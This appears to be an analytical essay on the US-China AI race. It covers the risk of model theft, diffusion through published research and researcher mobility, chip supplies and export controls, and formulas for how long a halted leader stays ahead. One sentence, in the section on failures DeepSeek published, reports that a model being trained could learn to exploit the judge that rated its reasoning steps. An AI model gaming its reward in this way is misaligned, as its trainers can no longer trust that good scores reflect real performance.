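If a follower can steal each new model soon after the leader trains it, racing ahead gives the leader very little. AI Futures Project argues that if American companies race to build superhuman AI with their present security, China could steal it almost immediately. It also raises the possibility, without forecasting it, that the United States would have a larger lead when AI reached that level if the companies slowed down and worked quickly to improve security.

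Suppose, as an invented example, that the United States leads China by six months and that China has a 5 percent chance each month of stealing the best American model. The chance of at least one theft within a year is then 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. If American companies could cut the monthly chance to 1 percent by slowing down and working on security, the chance over a year would fall to about 11 percent.

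How much a theft reduces the American lead depends on what China can do with the stolen model. If China can use it to keep pace with American research, one theft removes the lead for the rest of the year. If the United States raced, it would have a 54 percent chance of ending the year six months ahead and a 46 percent chance of ending it level, for an average lead of 3.2 months. Slowing down would give a larger average lead if it used up less than about 2.3 of the original six months.

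If China can run the stolen model but not build on it, theft shortens the lead much less. By the end of the year, a model stolen in the first few months would be no better than China's own. Only a theft in the last six months would still matter, and a theft three months before the end of the year would cut the lead to three months rather than to zero. Racing would produce an average lead of five months, so slowing down would be worthwhile only if it used up less than about 0.8 months of lead.

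The table shows how much of its six-month lead the United States could give up by slowing down before it became worse off on average, with results included for a 20 percent monthly chance of theft.

| Monthly chance of theft when racing | Chance over a year | Months it could give up if China can build on the model | Months it could give up if China can only run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
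| 20% | 93% | 5.5 | 3.0 |

If the chance of theft is 5 percent, the argument supports only a brief or mild slowdown, but at 20 percent it could justify giving up half the lead or more. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that chance. It may also vary from month to month, because a spy already inside a company could take one model after another until someone noticed. Thieves should also become better able to build on a stolen model as models improve at AI research, which strengthens the case for having good security before then.

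The example assumes that slowing down makes the companies more secure. If they could improve security just as quickly while racing, they would have no security reason to slow down. But protecting methods at levels 4 and 5 would itself slow them down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that the basic protections impose little burden, but that protection at those levels would change how researchers work. It could require isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on travel and communication. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that many researchers would quit if a government moved them to a secure military base and banned their phones.

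Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need security level 4 or 5 to start planning now, because new buildings, vetting programmes and supplier checks could take years. If the United States halted AI development, China would catch up in about a year, so companies would have to do much of the work before a slowdown began or choose measures they could finish within months. They could start with the weights, which would probably be faster to protect than methods because they are kept in fewer places.

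China also needs enough computing power to benefit from what it steals. In the scenario that *Why America Wins* defends, China steals both finished weights and research secrets but never fully closes a gap of three to six months, because it has fewer chips. If that is right, theft hurts the United States less than the example assumes, and there is less to gain from slowing down to prevent it.

Security has to improve at every company near the frontier. The leading American developers are only weeks apart in capability, so a thief who can't get into the most secure one can steal a nearly equal model from another. A company that slowed down alone to protect its weights would therefore do little to keep the capability from China.

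## Published research and researchers who change employers

Followers also learn a great deal without stealing anything. They read developers' announcements and papers, and they hire developers' former researchers. An announcement may reveal only that something is possible, or it may also describe the general approach. A full paper can contain a recipe. How much each helps depends on what the follower already has.

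### What rivals needed to match GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, in May 2020. The paper described the model's design and training settings, but OpenAI kept the weights and the training code. In a 2022 Rethink Priorities study, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the paper came out. Meta, which explicitly set out to replicate GPT-3, took 23 months.

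DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but in Cottier's view, it and Google had not known how useful such a large model would be, or how predictable the gains from making models larger were. For developers in general, computing power was the biggest obstacle, followed by a shortage of experienced engineers.

Public access to training settings and code mattered more to weaker groups. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, copied GPT-3's published training settings instead of searching for its own, which Cottier estimates saved it about a month. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by only about two weeks.

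OpenAI delayed publishing its GPT-3 paper by about four months, and DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by about nine. Cottier thinks the delays slowed rivals significantly, although he did not estimate by how much.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced the reasoning model o1. o1 solved 74 percent of the problems in an American mathematics competition from that year, against 12 percent for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and its charts showed accuracy rising steadily with more training and more thinking time. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the training data. It also hid the model's raw reasoning, partly for competitive advantage.

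Rivals followed quickly anyway. About ten weeks later, DeepSeek demonstrated a preview of R1 that narrowly beat OpenAI's model at competitive programming but trailed it on graduate-level science and logic puzzles, according to *Reasoning Revealed*. Alibaba released a reasoning model the same month, and Google released one in December. DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025, and *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that it beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in the company's own tests.

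OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months before announcing it. No competitor released a similar model in that time, but several did in about the next four months. As with GPT-3, the news that the approach worked seems to have greatly helped developers that already had strong models. The news probably wasn't the only cause, because rumours of a breakthrough at OpenAI had circulated since November 2023 and rivals' underlying models had improved in the meantime.

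DeepSeek published its method as well as its weights. It began with V3, a model it had already pre-trained, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question and earned a reward *r* for each one that was correct and in the right format. The algorithm, which DeepSeek had published in early 2024, then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

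advantage = (*r* − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and count only the reward for correctness, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. An older, widely used algorithm takes more computation because it needs a second model of similar size to judge the answers.

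According to the fuller version of *DeepSeek-R1*, this training alone raised the model's score on the mathematics competition from 16 to 78 percent. DeepSeek then added examples of clearly written reasoning and further rounds of training to make the final R1's output easier to read and improve its performance on other tasks.

Adding reasoning to DeepSeek's V3 model cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for V3 itself, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A developer that already had a strong model could therefore add reasoning for about a twentieth of the original model's cost. Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calling the reasoning model's release "a one-way ratchet forward" for AI capabilities worldwide.

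### Who used the recipe

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the first attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results. It lists 15 models that other groups trained with similar reinforcement learning methods, including models from ByteDance, StepFun and Xiaomi. Other groups took a shortcut and trained smaller models on R1's outputs.

DeepSeek had not released its training data or detailed settings, so the groups that followed had to assemble their own problems and work out which variations of the algorithm performed best. Many published what they found, and Zhang and colleagues list 16 public collections of problems suitable for this kind of training. Cottier had described the same pattern after GPT-3 and called it a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of data, tools and methods makes it easier for others to build the model itself.

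None of the 15 models had more than 32 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as R1, and all of them started from models that Chinese companies had already trained. They are good evidence that DeepSeek's method worked for other people, but not that a group without a strong model to start from could have built R1 from the paper. The survey also covers only public work, and a leading company that used the method had no reason to say so.

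The recipe greatly influenced open research. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American in September 2025 that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models.

### Whether the leaders now publish less

In 2022 Cottier estimated a 70 percent chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more secretive about their language models. Later evidence mostly fits that forecast. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, and most of the method out of its announcement of o1. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some strategically important papers by six months.

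After R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to The Korea Times (2025). He added that changing this was not its highest priority. OpenAI has since published the weights of some models, but weights don't reveal how a model was trained. These examples don't measure how much less the leaders publish, and outsiders can't count the papers that companies hold back.

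Many Chinese companies release their models' weights with detailed technical reports, as Chan (2026) told a House committee. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, wanted to prove to other Chinese engineers that a domestic team could produce "hardcore innovation", according to ChinaTalk. A follower also has less to lose by publishing, because the leader may already know what is in the paper.

The clearest examples of companies using this research come from China itself. Z.ai adopted a DeepSeek method that reduces the computing power needed to process long texts. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) found that Chinese companies had become good at adopting techniques from each other and from American companies.

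The leading American companies can read the same papers. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the R1 paper for Nature, said DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. Altman praised the work but played down its importance as research. The American companies reveal so little about their methods that outsiders can't tell how much they have borrowed. If they have borrowed a lot, Chinese publication speeds them up too, which would help them keep their lead.

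If American developers halted, Chinese developers would still learn from one another. Gan's model of catch-up time counts this learning as part of the follower's own progress, *a*, not as diffusion from the leader. If sharing among followers raised the second runner's unaided speed from 2 to 3 kilometres a month while the rope stayed the same, she would catch the stationary leader in just under ten months rather than twelve.

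### What a researcher takes to a new employer

Most papers describe what worked, but a researcher who changes employers also remembers what failed and which projects the company thought most promising, and has skills that are hard to write down. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has had to rank 300 internal projects, according to Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Someone who had seen that ranking could tell a new employer the top projects from memory.

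Suppose a laboratory has ten equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and needs a month to test each. On average it will find the right one in five and a half months. If a new employee knows that four of the others failed elsewhere, the average falls to three and a half. If the idea that works has been published, knowing about the four failures saves no time on that problem, though it may help with the next one. Knowing what failed is therefore most valuable when the leader has announced a result but withheld the method, as OpenAI did with o1.

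*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes two failures that DeepSeek, unusually, published. DeepSeek had tried rewarding individual steps of the model's reasoning, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model could learn to exploit the judge. It had also tried searching through many possible continuations of an answer, somewhat as a chess program does. This required a second model to rate unfinished answers, and that model proved hard to train. Both ideas had been popular guesses about how o1 worked. Knowing that they failed for DeepSeek could save other groups months, though another team might still make either one work.

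Even a detailed paper leaves followers to repeat much of the trial and error. By Cottier's rough estimates, GPT-3 needed $49 million of computing power. The final training run took $12 million of that, and experiments and failed attempts took the other three-quarters. Meta had the GPT-3 paper to work from, and newer chips made its project far cheaper, but experiments and failed attempts still took about 70 percent of its $6 million.

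Small settings can matter too, such as the one in R1's training that limits how far each update can change the model. According to the fuller version of *DeepSeek-R1*, too low a value makes the model worse and too high a value can make training unstable. The first version, published in January 2025, did not give the value DeepSeek used, and the fuller one came out that September, after peer review. Someone who left DeepSeek in January could have told a new employer the value immediately, though perhaps in breach of a confidentiality agreement.

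One new employee is unlikely to know everything about the work. The paper names 18 core contributors and credits different people with the algorithm, the mathematics tasks, the programming tasks and the training software. It marks five authors as having left the company, none of them core contributors.

### Movement between AI companies

Companies can slow this movement with non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. Michigan refused to enforce such clauses until 1985, when it reversed its policy, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming studied the effect in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009). They used patent records to track inventors between employers and compared Michigan with states that still refused to enforce the clauses.

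Inventors in Michigan became less likely to change employers than inventors elsewhere. The effect was stronger for people who worked in narrow technical fields or whose skills were specific to their company. The study shows that the law can keep inventors with their employers, but it does not measure how much longer those employers' ideas stayed secret.

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, does not enforce most non-compete clauses. Former OpenAI employees, several of whom had helped build GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. In summer 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other rivals for a new AI laboratory. Core Memory described OpenAI that December as a 500-person laboratory facing "constant recruiting raids".

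By the spring of 2026, Meta's Muse Spark was nine weeks behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. Meta's new staff may well have helped, but the company also had enormous computing power, so the nine-week gap does not show how much time they saved. The movement of researchers between American companies is one likely reason the companies' models are so close. It also makes it harder for one company to hold back alone, because researchers who wanted to continue could take what they knew to a rival.

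### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Movement between the United States and China is harder to trace. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the careers of the 223 researchers behind DeepSeek's first five papers. Only 24 percent had any ties to American institutions, and 63 percent of that group had spent just one year in the United States. According to the Hoover Institution, 171 of the 201 researchers whose careers could be traced with confidence were then at Chinese institutions, and 15 were at American ones.

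A Hoover Institution update in June 2026 extended the study to seven papers and 356 researchers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had worked or studied in the United States. They were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most now live in China.

The update found that 70 percent of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China. This is not the rate at which Chinese researchers return from America, because the study began with people who had written papers for a Chinese company. That sample would include many who had come back and miss most of those who stayed away. Estimating the rate of return would require starting with everyone who left China.

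The study also provides only weak evidence that DeepSeek's staff brought it secrets from American companies. Someone who spends a year at an American university can learn how to do research, but not how OpenAI trained o1. More than half of the researchers with known careers had no foreign affiliation, so they had not brought methods home from an American employer, though they could still have learned from American papers and models. Refusing to admit or hire Chinese researchers in the United States would therefore do little to slow those who already train and work entirely in China.

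### Reaching the same result independently

Two groups can also reach the same result without learning from each other, because they read the same older papers and often see the same next steps. In January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot published a report on training a model to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. The two companies had probably been working in parallel, though both had seen OpenAI announce o1. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm seven months before that announcement, so it was already working on related methods.

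DeepSeek has denied OpenAI's accusation about R1. It told reviewers of the R1 paper that the model had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, although the web pages used to train V3 contained some text from OpenAI's models. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure this was true, but he thought other groups' replications suggested that the recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples. Even if he is right, DeepSeek could still have used them.

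A short lag alone is weak evidence of copying. Suppose that two laboratories start work on the same problem at the same time, without contact, and that each needs 24 months on average, with a standard deviation of six months. If their times follow a bell curve, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about eight and a half months, so the laboratories have a 36 percent chance of finishing within four months of each other. If copying would raise that chance to 70 percent, a gap of less than four months would only about double the odds that one of them copied. Records of fraudulent accounts or stolen files, like those in the Anthropic and Google cases, are much better evidence.

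Independent discovery also limits what a leader can gain from secrecy. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and the research behind it, someone else would have found either the model's capabilities or the underlying principles in about six months, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 months. OpenAI kept o1 to itself for ten months, which is within that range. More companies now have the chips and staff to search for the next advance, so a leader's secret may not last as long, unless the next idea is much harder to find.

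## Chips, money and know-how as barriers to catching up

A follower that knows exactly how the leader made a model may still be unable to make a comparable one. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, for example, every model that other groups trained with methods like DeepSeek's was far smaller than R1. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and so do the experiments that come before it. The developer also needs engineers who have handled large training runs, and the money to pay for the chips.

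### How much computing power China has

Analysts often count AI chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the number of operations per second that Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China owns or rents about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second estimate, inferred from the computing power Chinese models need, is nearly the same.

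| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The world total was about 20 million, so China had roughly a seventh. If the United States could use all the rest, it would have about six times as much as China. AI Futures Project estimated a ratio of five to one for 2024, with 75 percent of advanced AI chips in the United States and 15 percent in China. Parrack's figure is nine to one. Rented chips may explain part of the disagreement, because leaving them out of ChinaTalk's total for China would raise the ratio from six to about ten.

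These totals go out of date quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google AI chips equivalent to two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is about 70 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

### What export controls do, and how companies get round them

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower connections between chips, and Washington banned those a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of its H200 but a lot of memory. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. Running a model depends heavily on memory, so ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for serving customers, though it is much worse for training. A count of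 H100-equivalents therefore understates what these chips add to China's ability to run models.

Smuggling is hard to estimate because most of the evidence comes from people who were caught. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That case alone led ChinaTalk to raise its estimate of the chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

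Renting chips is easier, since American export law covers their sale but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of connection delays. A run inside a single foreign data centre should avoid this problem, because the chips need fast links to one another, not to China.

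China's own chip industry is still small. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic chips in the table, and AI Futures Project notes that Huawei's best chips have relied on wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Memory is another bottleneck. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-speed memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte by then, up from nearly three times. On these figures, Huawei would have about 1 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

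American policy could change the balance faster than Huawei can. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028. The exports would also roughly double the computing power China has now, as estimated by ChinaTalk. But Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* notes that stricter American rules could curb smuggling, renting and distillation.

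AI Futures Project estimates that the controls also raise the price of computing power for Chinese companies by about 60 percent. These companies reportedly spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. If American companies paid the price without controls, the Chinese companies' spending would have bought less than a sixth as much computing power as the Americans' did.

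### Putting a country's chips into one project

No company can use all of its country's chips. AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. A government could give one project a larger share by moving chips to it from many companies.

In AI Futures Project's scenario, China puts 10 percent of the world's computing power into a single national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. That company has only 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power as the Chinese project, although the United States as a whole has five times as much as China. If the United States divided its chips among enough projects, China could take the lead.

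Combining the chips would be difficult. More than a third of the computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate is in foreign data centres, where China might lose access to it. Much of the rest comes from Chinese-made chips, whose software is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A national project would also take chips from companies that use them to serve customers.

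### Who benefits from better methods

Better methods reduce the computing power a given model needs, and better chips reduce the price of that power. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) study both effects together in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In one of their examples, training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

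They separate two effects of such improvements. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets each developer get a better model for the same money.

Suppose a model with a certain hacking skill takes 100 units of computing power to train, and better methods cut that requirement sixfold every year. The leader has 100 units, a follower has 20 and a start-up has one. The leader can train the model immediately. A year later the model takes about 17 units, so the follower can train it too, and the start-up can do so after a little more than two and a half years. But after one year the leader can do with its 100 units what would have taken 600 at the start, so it can train a model that the follower cannot.

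Each capability therefore spreads while the leader stays ahead. The leader's advantage shrinks only when further improvement stops being useful, as with programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s. But a lead only partly protects against dangerous skills, because an attacker with last year's hacking model can still do damage even if defenders have a better one.

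The best-equipped developers gain more than this example suggests, because they keep some of their methods private and continue to buy chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A leader that stopped training new models would give up the performance effect, but the access effect would continue as long as anyone was improving the methods.

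### Cheaper training and cheaper use

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They wrote a model's capability *C* as

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is the number of operations used in training, *k* is the benefit of extra computing power and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of the same generation used the same methods but different amounts of computing power. The average was 0.168. Among the best models from all developers, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

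The result is very sensitive to *k*. Depending on the Llama generation used, and allowing for statistical error, the gain could be anything from nothing to fiftyfold a year.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better methods have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so about 29,000 of them could finish such a run in 100 days. That many H100s would be about 1 percent of the computing power ChinaTalk thinks China has. Anthropic's strongest models may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on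 the forum LessWrong.

Seven months earlier, while arguing for stricter chip controls, Anthropic had written that most gains in capability historically came from using more computing power. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one covers more than a decade and the later one only recent years. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If final training runs are fairly small, a shortage of chips hurts a follower mostly by limiting how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve.

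Progress in methods may now be faster than sixfold a year. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the error OpenAI's models make when predicting unseen code after pre-training has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs can also reduce this error, so the change does not translate directly into a new rate of progress in methods.

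The cost of using a model is falling faster still. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Prices fall at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, and about fivefold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reviews other studies, whose estimates range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

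These are prices for running models that already exist. They fall partly because competition removes the premium that the first company could charge, which does not help a follower train its own model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that a consumer graphics card can run open models a year or less behind the frontier, but nobody could have trained those models on such a card. Cheaper running does lower the cost of one part of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model has to make many attempts at each task.

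### The lag that chips alone would cause

A simple formula shows how much of a follower's lag a shortage of chips could explain. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much computing power, both sides know the same methods, and those methods become *g* times as efficient each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level when the efficiency gain has made up for its missing chips, which happens after

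lag = ln *R* / ln *g* years.

With a fivefold disadvantage and a sixfold yearly gain, the lag is about 11 months. The table gives the lag in months for other values. The last column uses an 18-fold gain, which combines a sixfold gain from methods with a tripling of computing power on both sides.

| Leader's advantage in computing power | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold | 18-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
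| 2 to 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 to 1 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| 10 to 1 | 25 | 15 | 10 |

The lag grows with the logarithm of the leader's advantage in computing power, so even large changes in the number of chips have a modest effect. At a sixfold yearly gain, each halving of the follower's computing power adds 4.6 months. Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of ChinaTalk's estimate, so cutting off both would add about five months. A lag of 24 months, the upper end of what Anthropic hopes to achieve, would require a 36-fold advantage in computing power.

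The measured lag of about four to eight months is shorter than the predicted 11 months, and several factors could explain the difference. Computing power is growing while methods improve, and a tripling on both sides would shorten the predicted lag to seven months without any copying of models. The leading companies may also have a smaller advantage in the chips they devote to training than the national totals suggest. If that advantage were two to one, the formula would predict a lag of less than five months. Distillation could also explain some of the difference, since it lets a follower skip part of the research and data collection that the leader had to pay for.

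There may also be little difference to explain, because the lag between laboratories is probably longer than the measured lag between releases.

Other complications would lengthen the predicted lag. If the leader kept each new method secret for six months, and the follower didn't find it independently, the lag would be 17 months instead of 11. Some methods also work better in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A follower with fewer chips would gain less from such a technique even if it knew every detail.

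The formula has too many unknowns to show how much of followers' progress comes from distillation or theft. Its result can also match the measured lag by accident. For example, using the 13-fold fall in running costs as *g* gives a lag of seven and a half months, well within the measured range, even though that is the wrong rate for training.

### Skill that comes from practice

The formula assumes that anyone who knows a method can use it equally well. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, 1995) describes a case where this was not true, drawing on the history of bomb programmes and interviews with American weapons designers. The designers had elaborate computer simulations, but these simplified the physics, and judging when to trust the results took experience. New designers acquired that judgement over years by working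 with older ones and comparing predictions with real tests.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that countries could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons if design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors. A later government would have the documents but would need to reinvent much of the skill. They also observed that later bomb programmes often took longer than the Manhattan Project, although everyone knew by then that a bomb would work. Britain's took longer even with veterans of the American project, but a small budget may also have slowed it.

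An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s suggests a limit to the argument. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and in less than three years they produced a design the laboratory considered workable. They never had to build the bomb, which would have required many more kinds of practical skill.

In AI, a large training run is the closest equivalent to a weapons test. Researchers try ideas on small models first, but as Davidson's example shows, results from a small run can be a poor predictor of results from a large one. Large runs also teach engineers to recognise failures early and to decide whether to restart or carry on. A follower needs chips to get this practice, so a chip shortage also slows how fast it builds these skills. This barrier is much lower for the leading Chinese developers,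 which already have such practice, than for a government starting from nothing.

A leader that stopped training large models could also lose some of its own skill. A one-year halt would probably do little damage if the engineers stayed and kept running existing models. The risk would be greater in a halt of many years, which is closer to the case MacKenzie and Spinardi considered.

### Whether AI researchers lower the barrier

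AI systems now do part of the work that used to require experienced engineers. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. The evaluation group METR later investigated how much this had sped up the company's progress. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the increase (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

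So far, this evidence concerns a leader. Anthropic can use its newest models in research before anyone outside the company has them, so a follower that relies on released models has to use older ones. But those older models may be more useful to a follower that lacks experience. A current coding model could probably write most of the training code that EleutherAI lacked when it tried to reproduce GPT-3, and much faster than people did. Anthropic says Chinese developers already use American models to speed up their own research.

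AI systems that do research still need computing power, both to run and to test their ideas. AI Futures Project modelled a thousandfold increase in research talent, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers, and found that progress would speed up only 25-fold because chips are limited. Its conclusion that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would barely matter seems too strong, because four times as much talent would nearly double the speed of research if the same relationship held for smaller increases.

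AI assistance is therefore likely to help most where chips are plentiful and experience is scarce, as in a rich country with large data centres and few AI engineers. China's leading developers are in nearly the opposite position. They already have experienced engineers, and running AI systems as additional researchers would use some of their limited supply of chips.

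## How long a leader could stop before being overtaken

The AI Futures Project argues that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, although the American lead is only four to eight months. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would stop the flow of new models and algorithms.

The group gives the estimate in part of one sentence, without a calculation, in proposals it drafted in about a week. The group also treats the year as a reserve, since American companies could return to full speed if China were about to pull ahead.

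### Deriving the catch-up time

Gan's formula for the catch-up time comes from a single equation. Each month the follower advances by *a* on its own and closes a fraction *δ* of the gap *G* through diffusion, while a halted leader adds nothing to the gap:

d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + *δG*).

If *G*₀ is the gap on the day of the halt, the solution is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*) e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*.

The follower draws level when this reaches zero. Let *u* stand for *δG*₀/*a*, which is the follower's progress from diffusion on the day of the halt divided by its progress from its own research. Then

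catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*.

To compare this with the raw lead, suppose the follower was keeping pace before the halt. It was covering *a* + *δG*₀ a month, so the raw lead was *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves an expression in *u* alone:

catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

When *u* is close to zero, the ratio is about 1, and a leader that halts has only its raw lead. The ratio rises without limit as *u* increases.

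A year is twice a six-month lead, so the right-hand side must equal 2. It equals 1.85 when *u* is 3 and 2.01 when *u* is 4, so *u* is about 3.9. The follower would be getting 3.9 units of progress from the leader for every unit of its own, so diffusion would account for 80 percent of its progress. The catch-up formula then gives a *δ* of about 0.13, which means diffusion closes 13 percent of the gap each month.

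This version keeps *a* constant. In Gan's fuller version, computing power doubles every six months and AI models get better at research as they improve. The same lead and catch-up time imply that diffusion initially supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress and closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month.

### Slowing without stopping

If the leader keeps moving at speed *v*, the gap drifts towards (*v* − *a*)/*δ*. When *v* is at least *a*, the follower never overtakes the leader, because diffusion stops once the two are level. When *v* is smaller than *a*, the follower overtakes after ln(1 + *δG*₀/(*a* − *v*))/*δ* months, which is the formula for a halt with *a* − *v* in place of *a*.

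The table applies this to the two runners from the start. The second runner is 60 kilometres behind. She covers 2 kilometres a month by her own effort, and the rope initially adds another 8.

| First runner's speed (km a month) | Gap after a year (km) | Months she could then stop | Second runner overtakes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 12.1 | never |
| 5 | 30 | 8.3 | never |
| 2 | 12 | 4.4 | never |
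| 1 | 6 | 2.6 | 16.5 months |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.1 months |

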